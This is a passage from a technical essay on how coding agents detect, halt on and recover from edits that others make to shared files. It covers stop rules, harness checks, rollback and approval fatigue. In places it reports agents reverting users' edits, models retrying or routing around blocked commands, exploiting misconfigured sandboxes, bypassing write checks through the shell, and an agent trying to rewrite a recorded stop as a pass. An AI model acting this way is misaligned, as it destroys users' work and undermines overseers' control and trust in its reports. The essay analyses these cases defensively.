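| Decide whether to halt | The model, by interpreting the prompt | The model, by learned habit | The harness, by a fixed condition |
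| Halt | The model ends its turn | The model ends its turn | The harness refuses the call or suspends the session |

To compare the three, suppose again that the agent reads `billing.py` at 10:00 and the developer saves the rounding fix at 10:02.

### An instruction in the prompt

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex builds the text it sends to the model. The first request contains:

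- the model's instructions, including the stop rule for models that have one
- descriptions of the tools the model can call
- a message about the sandbox, which lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask for permission
- any further instructions from the user, which Codex collects from several places
- the working directory and the type of shell
- the user's request

Codex adds each tool call and its output to the end of this text until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another call. The model halts under the stop rule by writing such a message. If it requests another tool call instead, Codex runs the call, subject to the usual sandbox and approval settings.

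The save at 10:02 therefore doesn't change the prompt, which still contains the 10:00 copy of `billing.py`. Suppose the agent next runs the tests for `tax.py`. The output doesn't mention `billing.py`, so the model has no cue to apply the rule. At 10:03 the agent overwrites all of `billing.py` and erases the fix. If the agent happens to run `git diff` before it writes, the output includes the fix, but the model still has to recognise that the edit isn't its own and end its turn.

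The chance of a halt is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{halt}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{recognised})$$

Nobody has measured these three probabilities, but if each were 80%, the agent would halt in only about half of cases. Putting the instruction in capital letters can improve only the last one, the chance that the agent obeys, and even perfect obedience would raise the total only to 64%.

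A different instruction could improve the first factor. *SWE-Touch and the Shared Workspace Problem*, a blog post about Codex, recommends telling the agent to re-read every file before writing to it and to adjust its approach if the file has changed. The agent would then see the rounding fix without relying on luck, but it would still have to follow the instruction every time. The post doesn't report any test of this instruction.

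An agent may detect an unexpected change and still not stop. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained around October 2025 that if anyone changes, adds or moves files while Codex is working, Codex restores them to the previous commit as "clean up". If that is right, Codex detected the changes and either mistook them for its own leftovers or didn't follow its instructions.

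The user says this happens every time, but that is one person's experience, not a measured rate. The post doesn't name the model. It also includes no logs, so the prompt may not have contained the stop rule. The two replies suggest other ways to organise the work and neither confirm nor dispute the claim.

### What Codex tells the model about outside changes

A harness could make an instruction much more dependable by notifying the model whenever a file changes. Codex probably doesn't do this. In Bolin's account from January 2026, the message about the agent's environment gives only the working directory and the shell, and new information about files comes in through tool results. Notifications could have been added since then. *SWE-Touch and the Shared Workspace Problem* says that Codex version 0.147.0 does not track outside changes and put them into the model's context, but it cites no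 source.

Codex already has a suitable way to deliver such a notice. When the user changes a setting mid-conversation, Codex adds a message to the end of the prompt where possible, instead of editing an earlier message. This saves money because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only for the part of a new prompt that exactly matches the beginning of the old one. Adding a short notice at the end that `billing.py` had changed would preserve that match.

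Replacing the old copy of the file, as Concord does, would force the servers to reprocess everything after it. Giving the model a notice instead takes less computation but is less effective, since models in the Concord experiment often kept using the old text after a notice.

### Training against a simulated user

OpenAI has trained its coding models to leave users' edits alone. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning: a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. While the model worked, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with what it was doing, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5.3-Codex.

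OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The later scores come from the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher is better, and the scores are presumably the share of test runs in which the model succeeded.

| Model | Avoidance score | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
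| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, recent version | 0.88 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

OpenAI doesn't say how many test runs it did, what the tasks were, or whether the test stayed the same throughout, so small differences between models may mean little.

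Training may also not explain the whole rise from 0.66 to 0.90. The biggest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI also added the prompting about conflicting edits. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwrites, and that it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them without that prompting. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored slightly below GPT-5.5. The older scores thus reflect some mixture of training and instructions, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would separate their effects. It says it wanted GPT-5.6 to be more autonomous, which may also be why it had been narrowing the stop rule.

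An agent could presumably get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also reports how often a model both preserved the user's changes and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If both measures cover the same runs, Sol preserved the user's changes but failed the task in 39% of runs. Some of those failures could have been sensible stops to ask a question, but the scores don't distinguish them from bad code.

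### Undoing only its own work

Leaving someone else's edit alone is easier for an agent than separating it from the agent's own work. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added training that required the agent to undo its own changes after a long run while protecting a simulated user's work. The table shows scores on a deliberately difficult test of this skill, including OpenAI's later result for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
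|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work in these tests. Rewarding the model for not reverting users' edits evidently didn't teach it to distinguish those edits from its own when it had a legitimate reason to revert some edits. GPT-5.5 did much better but still failed to preserve the user's work in over 40% of the tests. Developers would be wise to commit their own edits before telling an agent to undo what it just did.

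### Learning to stop

None of this training specifically rewards stopping. A model that doesn't revert an edit earns the reward whether it asks the user about the edit, works around it, builds on it or never notices it.

Suppose a model with this training sees the 10:02 fix in the output of `git diff`. It is less likely to run `git checkout -- billing.py`, but it will probably include the fix in its refactoring and carry on, which in this case is better than halting. But if the edit is wrong and contradicts the user's request, a habit of leaving edits alone could make the agent keep it, as GPT 5.5 did in one of the published SWE-Touch cases.

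The model can't react to the fix if no tool result shows it. Training could still teach the model to re-read files before writing to them, if it lost the reward whenever it worked from an old copy and overwrote an edit. OpenAI doesn't say whether training counted such an accident as a reversion, though the GPT-5.6 test does cover overwriting.

Teaching a model when to stop would require a simulated user who answers questions and a reward that depends on whether each stop was worthwhile. An agent rewarded for every stop would halt over changes as minor as a formatter run, while one rewarded only for finishing tasks would seldom ask.

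In another setting, OpenAI has trained models to follow confirmation policies, which are instructions on when an agent must pause for the user's approval. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of these models, with and without such a policy, in workplace software such as email and project management, where an agent could cause harm by sending, buying or deleting something.

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and it took no destructive actions with or without the policy. These rates aren't comparable with the avoidance scores, because the tests that produced them don't involve edits by someone else.

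Sol's improvement is good evidence that an instruction to pause can work when training supports it. However, the policy covers actions the agent itself is about to take. The model always has information about those actions, but it may never receive any about the developer's save.

### A check in the harness

A harness can enforce a halt even if the model doesn't stop on its own, because the model can act only through the harness. Before each write, the harness checks whether the file's version has changed since the agent last read it, using its write log to exclude the agent's own changes. If someone else has changed the file, the harness either refuses the write and returns an error, or suspends the session and asks the user.

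When the agent submits its refactored file at 10:03, the comparison detects the rounding fix and the harness blocks the write. If the harness only refuses the write, the agent gets an error and keeps working, so this isn't a hard stop. If the harness also suspends the session, it sends nothing more to the model until the developer answers. The model can't ignore the suspension because it produces tool calls only when the harness prompts it for a next step.

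Either way, the check runs only when the agent tries to write, so the response comes a minute after the save. An agent that first spent half an hour running tests would work from the old copy all that time. The harness could stop the agent sooner by comparing the files after every tool call.

If every write by the agent goes through the check, the agent can't overwrite a version of a file that it hasn't read, unless the file changes in the short gap between the comparison and the write. This holds even if the model is badly trained or has lost its instructions in compaction. The check does not control what the agent does with the developer's fix after reading it.

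When software refuses a write, the model also still decides what to do next. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test of this using Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the second model finds a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get round the refusal in any run.

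Both models were more persistent when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards and mostly in low-stakes situations. Still, a file-changed error resembles an access-denied error more than an explicit ban. The agent should reread the file, but it might instead write to it by another route. A harness that refuses writes should therefore state in the error what the agent may do next.

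### Ways around the check

If only the editing tool runs the check, an agent can bypass the check through the shell, by overwriting `billing.py` with a line of Python or discarding the developer's fix with `git checkout -- billing.py`. Agents make many ordinary edits with scripts, so this can happen without the agent meaning to avoid the check.

*SWE-Touch and the Shared Workspace Problem* includes a sample script that compares a file's current hash with a stored one and blocks the tool call if they differ. The script gets the file's name from a field in the call and approves the call if that field is empty. A shell command normally has no such field, so the script would let it through. The post also attaches the script to an event called `PostToolUse`, which, judging by its name, occurs after the tool has run, too late to prevent a write.

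Codex's sandbox is harder to bypass because the operating system enforces it. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, and seccomp and Landlock on Linux, so a Python script is subject to the same limits as any other command. The sandbox restricts which folders a command can write to, but within those folders the command can overwrite any version of a file. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. According to Bolin, tools that the user connects from other sources have to provide their own safeguards.

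A harness could use the same operating-system features to make the source files read-only for shell commands, so that the agent can edit them only through the checked tool. Formatters and many Git commands would then fail unless the harness provided checked versions of them. The harness could instead run each command on a copy of the workspace and apply the version check to every changed file before copying it back. This would take more time and disk space, but the agent could keep using its ordinary commands.

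Even if every write goes through the check, an agent that has read the rounding fix can still drop it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the collaborator's method in SWE-Shift. Comparing each write with the developer's lines would catch this, but it would also flag a proper refactoring that moves or rewrites those lines. Keeping the fix therefore depends largely on the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to protect the user's changes in about one in six of OpenAI's tests.

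## Halting and resuming without leaving the workspace broken

An agent can report that it has stopped while a program it started keeps editing files. "Stop" can mean that the model ends its turn, that the harness blocks further writes, or that the harness ends every process the agent started.

| Kind of stop | Effect | What can still change the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| The model ends its turn | The model requests no more tool calls | Servers, file watchers and background subagents |
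| The harness refuses writes | No agent can edit through the harness's tools | Programs that write to the disk directly |
| The harness ends the agent's processes | Those programs write nothing more | Scheduled jobs and work on other machines, such as a deployment |

Suppose the agent has started a file watcher, a program that rebuilds or reformats source files whenever they change. The agent notices the rounding fix in `billing.py`, ends its turn and asks the developer what to do. The developer starts on a second correction, but the watcher is still running and rewrites the file at every save. A background subagent could do more harm, because it chooses its own edits and may not have been told that the main agent stopped.

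Coding tools often have separate commands for stopping the agent and stopping its background tasks. In OpenAI's *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, a change to Codex, interrupting a turn leaves background terminals running, and the user ends them with `/stop`. This suits someone who wants to correct the agent but keep a test server running. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a guide to Claude Code, lists Esc for interrupting the agent and another shortcut for killing background subagents. Background commands end when Claude Code exits. A user who only interrupts the agent may therefore leave a background task writing to the workspace.

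### Stop categories for machines

Engineers who build industrial machines have a standard vocabulary for this. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops by what happens to the power. JVL, a motor manufacturer, gives the definitions in one of its manuals:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, so the machine comes to rest in an uncontrolled way.
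- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm that keeps to its path as it slows down in a category 2 stop. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, operators may use categories 0 and 1 in case of danger, but not category 2.

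Killing every process corresponds to a category 0 stop. It is fast, but a program killed during a write can leave a partial file. In a category 1 stop, the harness would let the current write finish, shut the processes down in order and then kill any that remain. Codex's interrupt is closer to category 2 because it leaves background terminals running. GitHub describes Ctrl+C in Copilot CLI, its terminal coding agent, as a "hard stop", but it lets a file write in progress finish and cancels only the remaining planned changes.

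For an unexpected change, category 1 seems the best default because it ends everything that could write to the shared files, but avoids interrupting a write partway through. A machine is normally safe once it has stopped, but a workspace can still be broken when nothing is writing to it.

### Four files out of nine

Suppose the agent is renaming a function from `compute_total` to `invoice_total`. `billing.py` defines the function, and eight other files call it. The agent has changed `billing.py`, `tax.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py` when it notices that the developer has saved the rounding fix in `billing.py`. The other five files still call `compute_total`, which no longer exists.

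| Response | The program | The rounding fix |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Broken in five files | Survives |
| Finish the rename | Works, unless someone has added a call to the old name | Survives if every write passes a version check |
| Restore the four files from old copies | Works | Lost |
| Undo only the agent's edits | Works, unless someone has started using the new name | Survives |

If the agent halts at once, it does nothing further to the developer's work, but the developer may run the tests, get errors from five files and blame the rounding fix. Finishing the rename might take the agent only a minute, but it would break the Codex stop rule, and the agent would be assuming that the developer still wants the rename. If the developer's edit had added a different function also called `invoice_total`, finishing would make five more files use a name that two functions share.

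Sometimes a much smaller write makes the program work, though many half-finished changes have no such shortcut. After re-reading `billing.py`, the agent could add the line `compute_total = invoice_total`, so that both names refer to the same function, and then halt. This resembles a category 1 stop, because the agent keeps its ability to write only until it reaches a safe state.

Halting at once is the better default because the developer can still finish or undo the rename afterwards. A short controlled finish makes sense when other people need a working program before the developer can answer, for instance overnight, and when the external edit clearly doesn't affect the task.

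### Undoing only the agent's edits

Rolling back an agent's edit can destroy the work that the stop was meant to protect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the text before the edit, the text after it and the current text, and tried to remove only what the agent had added.

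| Later edit by someone else | Whole-file copy | Copy, if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result held for all four versions of the test text. The versions differed only in their characters and line endings, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi made the edits one after another and didn't test saving a file during the rollback.

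In the rename example, the harness can likewise use the write log to reverse the agent's patch to the function's name while keeping the developer's fix elsewhere in `billing.py`. If the two edits overlap, the harness should leave the decision to a person.

Checking each file separately is not enough. Copilot CLI now skips any file that no longer matches what Copilot last wrote. In the rename example, this rule would restore `tax.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py` but skip `billing.py`, which contains the developer's fix. All eight calling files would then use the old name while `billing.py` defined only the new one, so the rollback would increase the number of broken files from five to eight. A harness should therefore work out the result for all four files before changing any of them, and cancel the whole rollback if any file can't be restored safely.

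Even a complete rollback of the agent's edits can break the developer's code. If the developer has meanwhile written a new call to `invoice_total`, the rollback leaves that call in place but removes the function it needs. The harness can preserve the developer's text automatically, but somebody has to run the tests to find out whether the code still works.

An earlier copy of GitHub's documentation describes a rewind that reset the entire workspace, including the user's manual edits, and deleted any files created after the restore point. The rewind couldn't be undone. GitHub's newer page describes a safer method but still includes a warning about these effects, presumably left over by mistake.

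Cursor has had similar trouble. In the forum thread *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*, Cursor says that each chat saves copies of whole files and that reverting one chat overwrites what other agents have written to those files. A revert also misses some changes by subagents, according to a reply in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. The suggested workaround is `git reset`, which could also erase the developer's uncommitted edits. Changes may also revert without the user's request when the user stops an agent, which Cursor calls a known issue in its reply to *Cursor randomly reverts code without consent... recurring*.

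The problem also occurs in databases and Git. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a database table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased that row. In a Git test, a contributor committed a change after the agent did, so the command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. A safer database undo worked like a version check, restoring the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written.

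### Migrations, messages and compensation

Some effects can't be cleanly undone. Suppose the agent also ran a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, before the halt, and it deleted a column. Restoring the four source files doesn't bring the data back, and although restoring last night's backup does, it also erases everything customers have entered since. If the agent has emailed the team about the new function name, people may already have acted on the message.

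Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email fails the last condition as soon as it arrives, even if nobody has read it.

When an exact undo is impossible, a compensating action can limit the damage. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that reverses its effects. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans such operations when it sets up an agent's workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for relying on the model to find the inputs for these operations, because an invented input could cause a second accident.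 If the agent has already sent an email, the compensating action would be a second email with a correction, which helps only those who read it in time.

Staging avoids leaving the workspace broken by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stages a whole task. File changes go into a separate layer, called shadow state, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. If the task passes its checks, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. If the task fails, Cordon discards both.

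With Cordon, halting after four files would leave all nine files in the real workspace in their old form, and nobody would have received an email. The rounding fix would be in the real `billing.py` and the rename in the shadow copy, so applying the rename would still require a version check or a merge. Cordon can't stage changes made through tools it doesn't support, so it blocks those tools or records that the change was made outside its control.

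Staging also requires knowing in advance which actions are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI assistance, and his ratings matched the draft for only 75. He rated most of the others as harder to reverse than the draft had. It is therefore safer to treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible by default.

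### What checkpoints cost

Few systems for long-running agents can return to a checkpoint. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo external effects in even fewer.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's rollback on five scripted failures. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon caught every harmful effect before it became permanent, while methods based on existing defences caught 14. These workflows were built around leaks, sensitive writes and mass deletions, so the results don't show how well Cordon would work when a developer is editing the same files.

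Saving the memory of running programs takes much longer. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that a checkpoint took 839.8 milliseconds in CubeSandbox and 1,072 in E2B, two systems that run agents in isolated environments. The agent has to wait for each checkpoint, so saving one before each of 100 tool calls would add roughly a minute and a half.

The alternative, which looks less demanding, is to copy the files back and repeat the agent's earlier actions. In DeltaBox's measurements, this took 14.2 seconds per restore, with only 4% of that time spent copying and 51% spent repeating the actions. Repeating the actions is also dangerous if one of them sent a message.

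For most coding tasks, a log of the agent's patches and a copy of each file from before its first edit are probably enough. Checkpoints of running programs make more sense when the agent's work depends on a process that takes a long time to start.

### The stop report

Whoever resumes the work needs to know what state it is in. A useful report on the half-finished rename might contain:

| Item | Example |
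|---|---|
| What changed | Line 80 of `billing.py` now rounds each amount before adding it to the total. The agent's copy from 10:00 has the old line. |
| Why it looks external | The write log contains no edit to that line, and none of the agent's programs has written to the file since 10:00. |
| What is half done | Four files use `invoice_total`. The other five, including `refunds.py`, still call `compute_total` and will fail. The agent has sent no messages and changed no databases. |
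| What is still running | The test server, which only reads the source files. The harness has stopped the file watcher. |
| What the person must decide | Should the agent keep the new rounding and finish the rename, or keep the rounding and undo the rename? |

The harness should fill in everything in the report except the question. It has the write log and the list of processes, which may no longer be in the model's context after compaction. The harness should also store the report where the model can't edit it, because in Abdo and Brom's logs, the agent that ran the checks tried to change a recorded stop to a pass.

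The agent should say that the change "looks external", not "you changed this", since the user may not have made the edit. Its question should offer specific choices, since a developer who reads only "How would you like to proceed?" has to reconstruct the situation before answering. If it may be hours before anyone returns, the agent should also report whether the program currently works.

### Resuming

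Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a page for users of its motor drives, requires that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. For an agent, the equivalent hazard is that the developer's answer releases a write that the harness had been holding back. That write contains the old `billing.py`, so the harness must throw it away. Resuming then takes six steps:

1. Check that nothing the agent started is still writing to the files.
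2. Take a new baseline, but keep the old one and its write log until the rename is complete. Without them, the harness can no longer undo the first four edits.
3. Re-read `billing.py` and any other file that has changed. Doing this after taking the baseline matters, because an edit between the two then shows up as a new change. In the opposite order, the edit would be part of the baseline but missing from the agent's context.
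4. Discard conclusions that depend on the old text, such as a test result from before the fix or a summary of how `billing.py` rounds. Removing old dialogue brought most agents in SWE-Shift more benefit than refreshing the current state.
5. Revise the plan. The developer may have added a tenth file that calls `compute_total`, so the agent has to search for the old name again and can't just work through the five files left on its list.
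6. Run the tests for `billing.py` and everything that calls it. If no test covers the new rounding, check separately that the fix is still there.

A resumed agent must not forget what it has already done outside the workspace. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always roll back an agent's context by truncating it, but can roll back only part of the outside world. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before an external action it had completed. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, but in none of ten trials without a restore. The trials used one model and simulated services, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

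An ordinary interruption can also lead an agent to repeat actions it has already taken. According to OpenAI's *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, Codex used to leave no sign in the conversation that a turn had ended early, so the model might, for example, reopen a pull request (a proposal to merge code). Codex now adds a hidden message that the turn was aborted. *AgentRewind* (2026) goes further by restoring the agent's context together with its environment and keeping information from the failed attempt.

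A resumed agent needs current copies of the files and a record of the external actions it took before the halt. For example, the harness can delete the outdated text of `billing.py` from the context, but it should keep a line saying that the agent has already emailed the team.

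## How hard stops fail in use

After every hard stop, the developer has to answer the agent, and the agent has to re-read its files and revise its plan, so false alarms quickly add up to a lot of wasted work. The first calculation below uses illustrative numbers because nobody seems to have published error rates for a detector of external changes.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose a session contains 200 changes, of which 2 are external and 198 are self-caused. The detector flags 95% of external changes and 3% of self-caused ones. On average it raises

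$$2 \times 0.95 + 198 \times 0.03 = 1.9 + 5.94 \approx 7.8$$

alarms, and only 1.9 of them are right. The detector is wrong about just 3% of the agent's own changes, but there are 99 times as many of those as external ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of a session without a false alarm is $0.97^{198}$, or about 0.2%.

Catching every external change would add only 0.1 correct alarms per session, so nearly all the improvement has to come from attribution. The table shows this for a detector that still catches 95% of external changes.

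| Self-caused changes flagged | False alarms per session | Alarms that are right | Sessions with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 49% | 14% |
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 71% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 91% | 82% |

The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in roughly 1,900 changes, for nine sessions in ten to pass without a false alarm.

The 0.4% row matches a false-alarm rate that Anthropic reports from real use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It judges whether an action is dangerous, not who changed a file, but its false alarms add up over a long task in the same way. Anthropic writes that even this rate would be a serious problem in long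 tasks if every false alarm ended the session. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent therefore looks for a safer route and continues working.

Real errors are probably not independent. Suppose the agent causes its 198 changes through 20 commands, and the harness gets each command either entirely right or entirely wrong. With a 3% error rate per command, 54% of sessions would have no false alarm. Dependent errors are also easier to fix, because a few programs may cause most of them. In Abdo and Brom's logs, one file-synchronisation program accounted for three of the four stops.

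### Reports of false alarms

Claude Code users have run into the error "File has been unexpectedly modified" when the agent tried to edit a file. The error blocks the edit but lets the agent continue, whereas a hard stop based on the same check would have halted the agent each time.

Users had to guess why Claude Code reported that files had been unexpectedly modified. The blog post *Fix - Claude: 'File has been unexpectedly modified'* recommends telling the agent to use complete Windows paths, with drive letters and backslashes, for every file operation. Other users recommended relative paths instead. Developers have since identified several causes of such errors in Claude Code and similar tools.

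A hard stop can trigger needlessly when a file's timestamp changes but its text does not. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, cloud-synchronisation services and antivirus programs on Windows often update a file's modification time without editing the file. Claude Code then compares the text and allows the edit if nothing has changed, provided the agent had read the whole file. This is inferred from the tool's behaviour, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

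Mismatched clocks have a similar effect. The developer anandgupta42 describes a case in *fix: eliminate stale file race condition and fix error misclassification* (2026), a change to a coding agent based on the open-source program OpenCode. The agent's harness recorded the computer's clock time when the agent read a file, then compared it before a write with the file's modification time, which came from the file system's clock. The two clocks could disagree on network drives and in WSL, which runs Linux programs on Windows. The median gap was 651 milliseconds and the harness tolerated only 50, so it could treat the agent's own last write as someone else's.

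The developer blamed this for 54% of about 4,500 validation errors over two days. One user's agent retried a single file 782 times, which could be almost a third of those errors, so the count is a poor measure of how many people were affected. The fix records the file's own modification time at each read, but it can miss a real edit on file systems with coarse timestamps.

Formatters are harder to handle because they do change the text. Some users have Claude Code run a formatter after each edit, and the agent's next edit to the file could then fail with "File content has changed". Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.90, in April 2026, without saying how. The harness had to detect that the change came from the formatter it had run, and comparing the text would not have shown that.

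Line endings could also cause false alarms, though none of these reports lists them as a cause. Windows traditionally ends a line with two characters and Linux with one, so converting a file from one style to the other invisibly changes every line. Claude Code reportedly converts text to one style before matching and restores the original style when it writes.

Besides wasting time, a false alarm can lead a user to lose work. In *“The content of the file is newer” popup appears unexpectedly*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports being warned about a newer version of a file that nobody else was editing. Cursor offered to overwrite the file or revert the user's changes, and the user asked which was safe. Either choice discards one version, so a wrong guess could destroy work that was in no danger before the warning.

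There seem to be no public reports of Codex halting at its own changes or at generated files. *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* reports that Codex didn't halt when it should have. The lack of reports doesn't show that false stops are rare, because a developer who types "carry on" and gets a finished task has little reason to post about it. When OpenAI narrowed the rule for GPT-5.4, it told the model that unexpected changes may be autogenerated, which suggests that OpenAI had seen such stops.

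### People who approve by habit

If three in four alarms are false, a developer soon learns that the usual answer is "continue". Nobody has measured this for stops triggered by external changes. The closest evidence is about permission prompts, where the agent asks before running a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could mean most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

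The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported making auto mode the default. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even 17% is a poor result for a clearly dangerous command.

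Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, which lets the agent run almost anything. A stop rule in the agent's instructions is even easier to disable, because the user only has to add a line telling the agent to ignore outside changes.

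The main remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask in three. A second model could screen external changes in the same way, reading each diff and passing on only those that seem to need a decision. It would make some mistakes. In a test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through.

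How the agent words its question probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but people also seem to consider a question more carefully when it is about the work itself. An agent that asks "Should I keep your new rounding rule?" is therefore likely to get a better answer than one that asks "A file changed. Continue?"

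When a developer has approved the same kind of change several times, the harness could suggest an exception for only that kind of change. The developer would then be less tempted to turn off the whole rule.

### Runs with nobody to answer

An agent that stops at 11 p.m. because a file was reformatted may wait until morning for a reply. In a scheduled run, it may have no way to ask a user whether to continue. Claude Code's auto mode normally hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead, which can leave work half finished.

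A recent change to Claude Code shows how quickly a new confirmation prompt can get in the way. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before any web request or shell command sent the user's account email address to the network. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check to shell commands that contain the address and also name a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. Claude Code now blocks those commands without prompting, and Anthropic notes that scheduled runs no longer stop at the prompt.

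There are several ways to handle an alarm when the user is away:

- **Refuse and continue.** A Claude Code setting added on 6 November denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission, and the agent carries on. For an external change, the harness would refuse the write to `billing.py` while the agent worked on other files.
- **Pause and resume.** Since version 2.1.89, a user's script can make an unattended Claude Code session pause at a tool call. When someone resumes the session, the script checks the call again.
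- **Ask somewhere else.** Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. A small model approved routine actions automatically, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Refusing and continuing suits the rounding fix because only one file is in doubt. If all the remaining work depends on that file, however, the agent may spend the night building on a guess. A Slack message helps only if someone is awake to read it. The user should therefore choose the fallback before leaving and give the agent a default that deletes nothing, such as keeping the outside edit and saving the agent's version under another name.

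### Two agents that stop each other

Two agents in one directory can halt each other even if neither makes a mistake, for example when both follow the broadest trigger and check `git status` regularly.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Edits `billing.py` | Edits `tax.py` |
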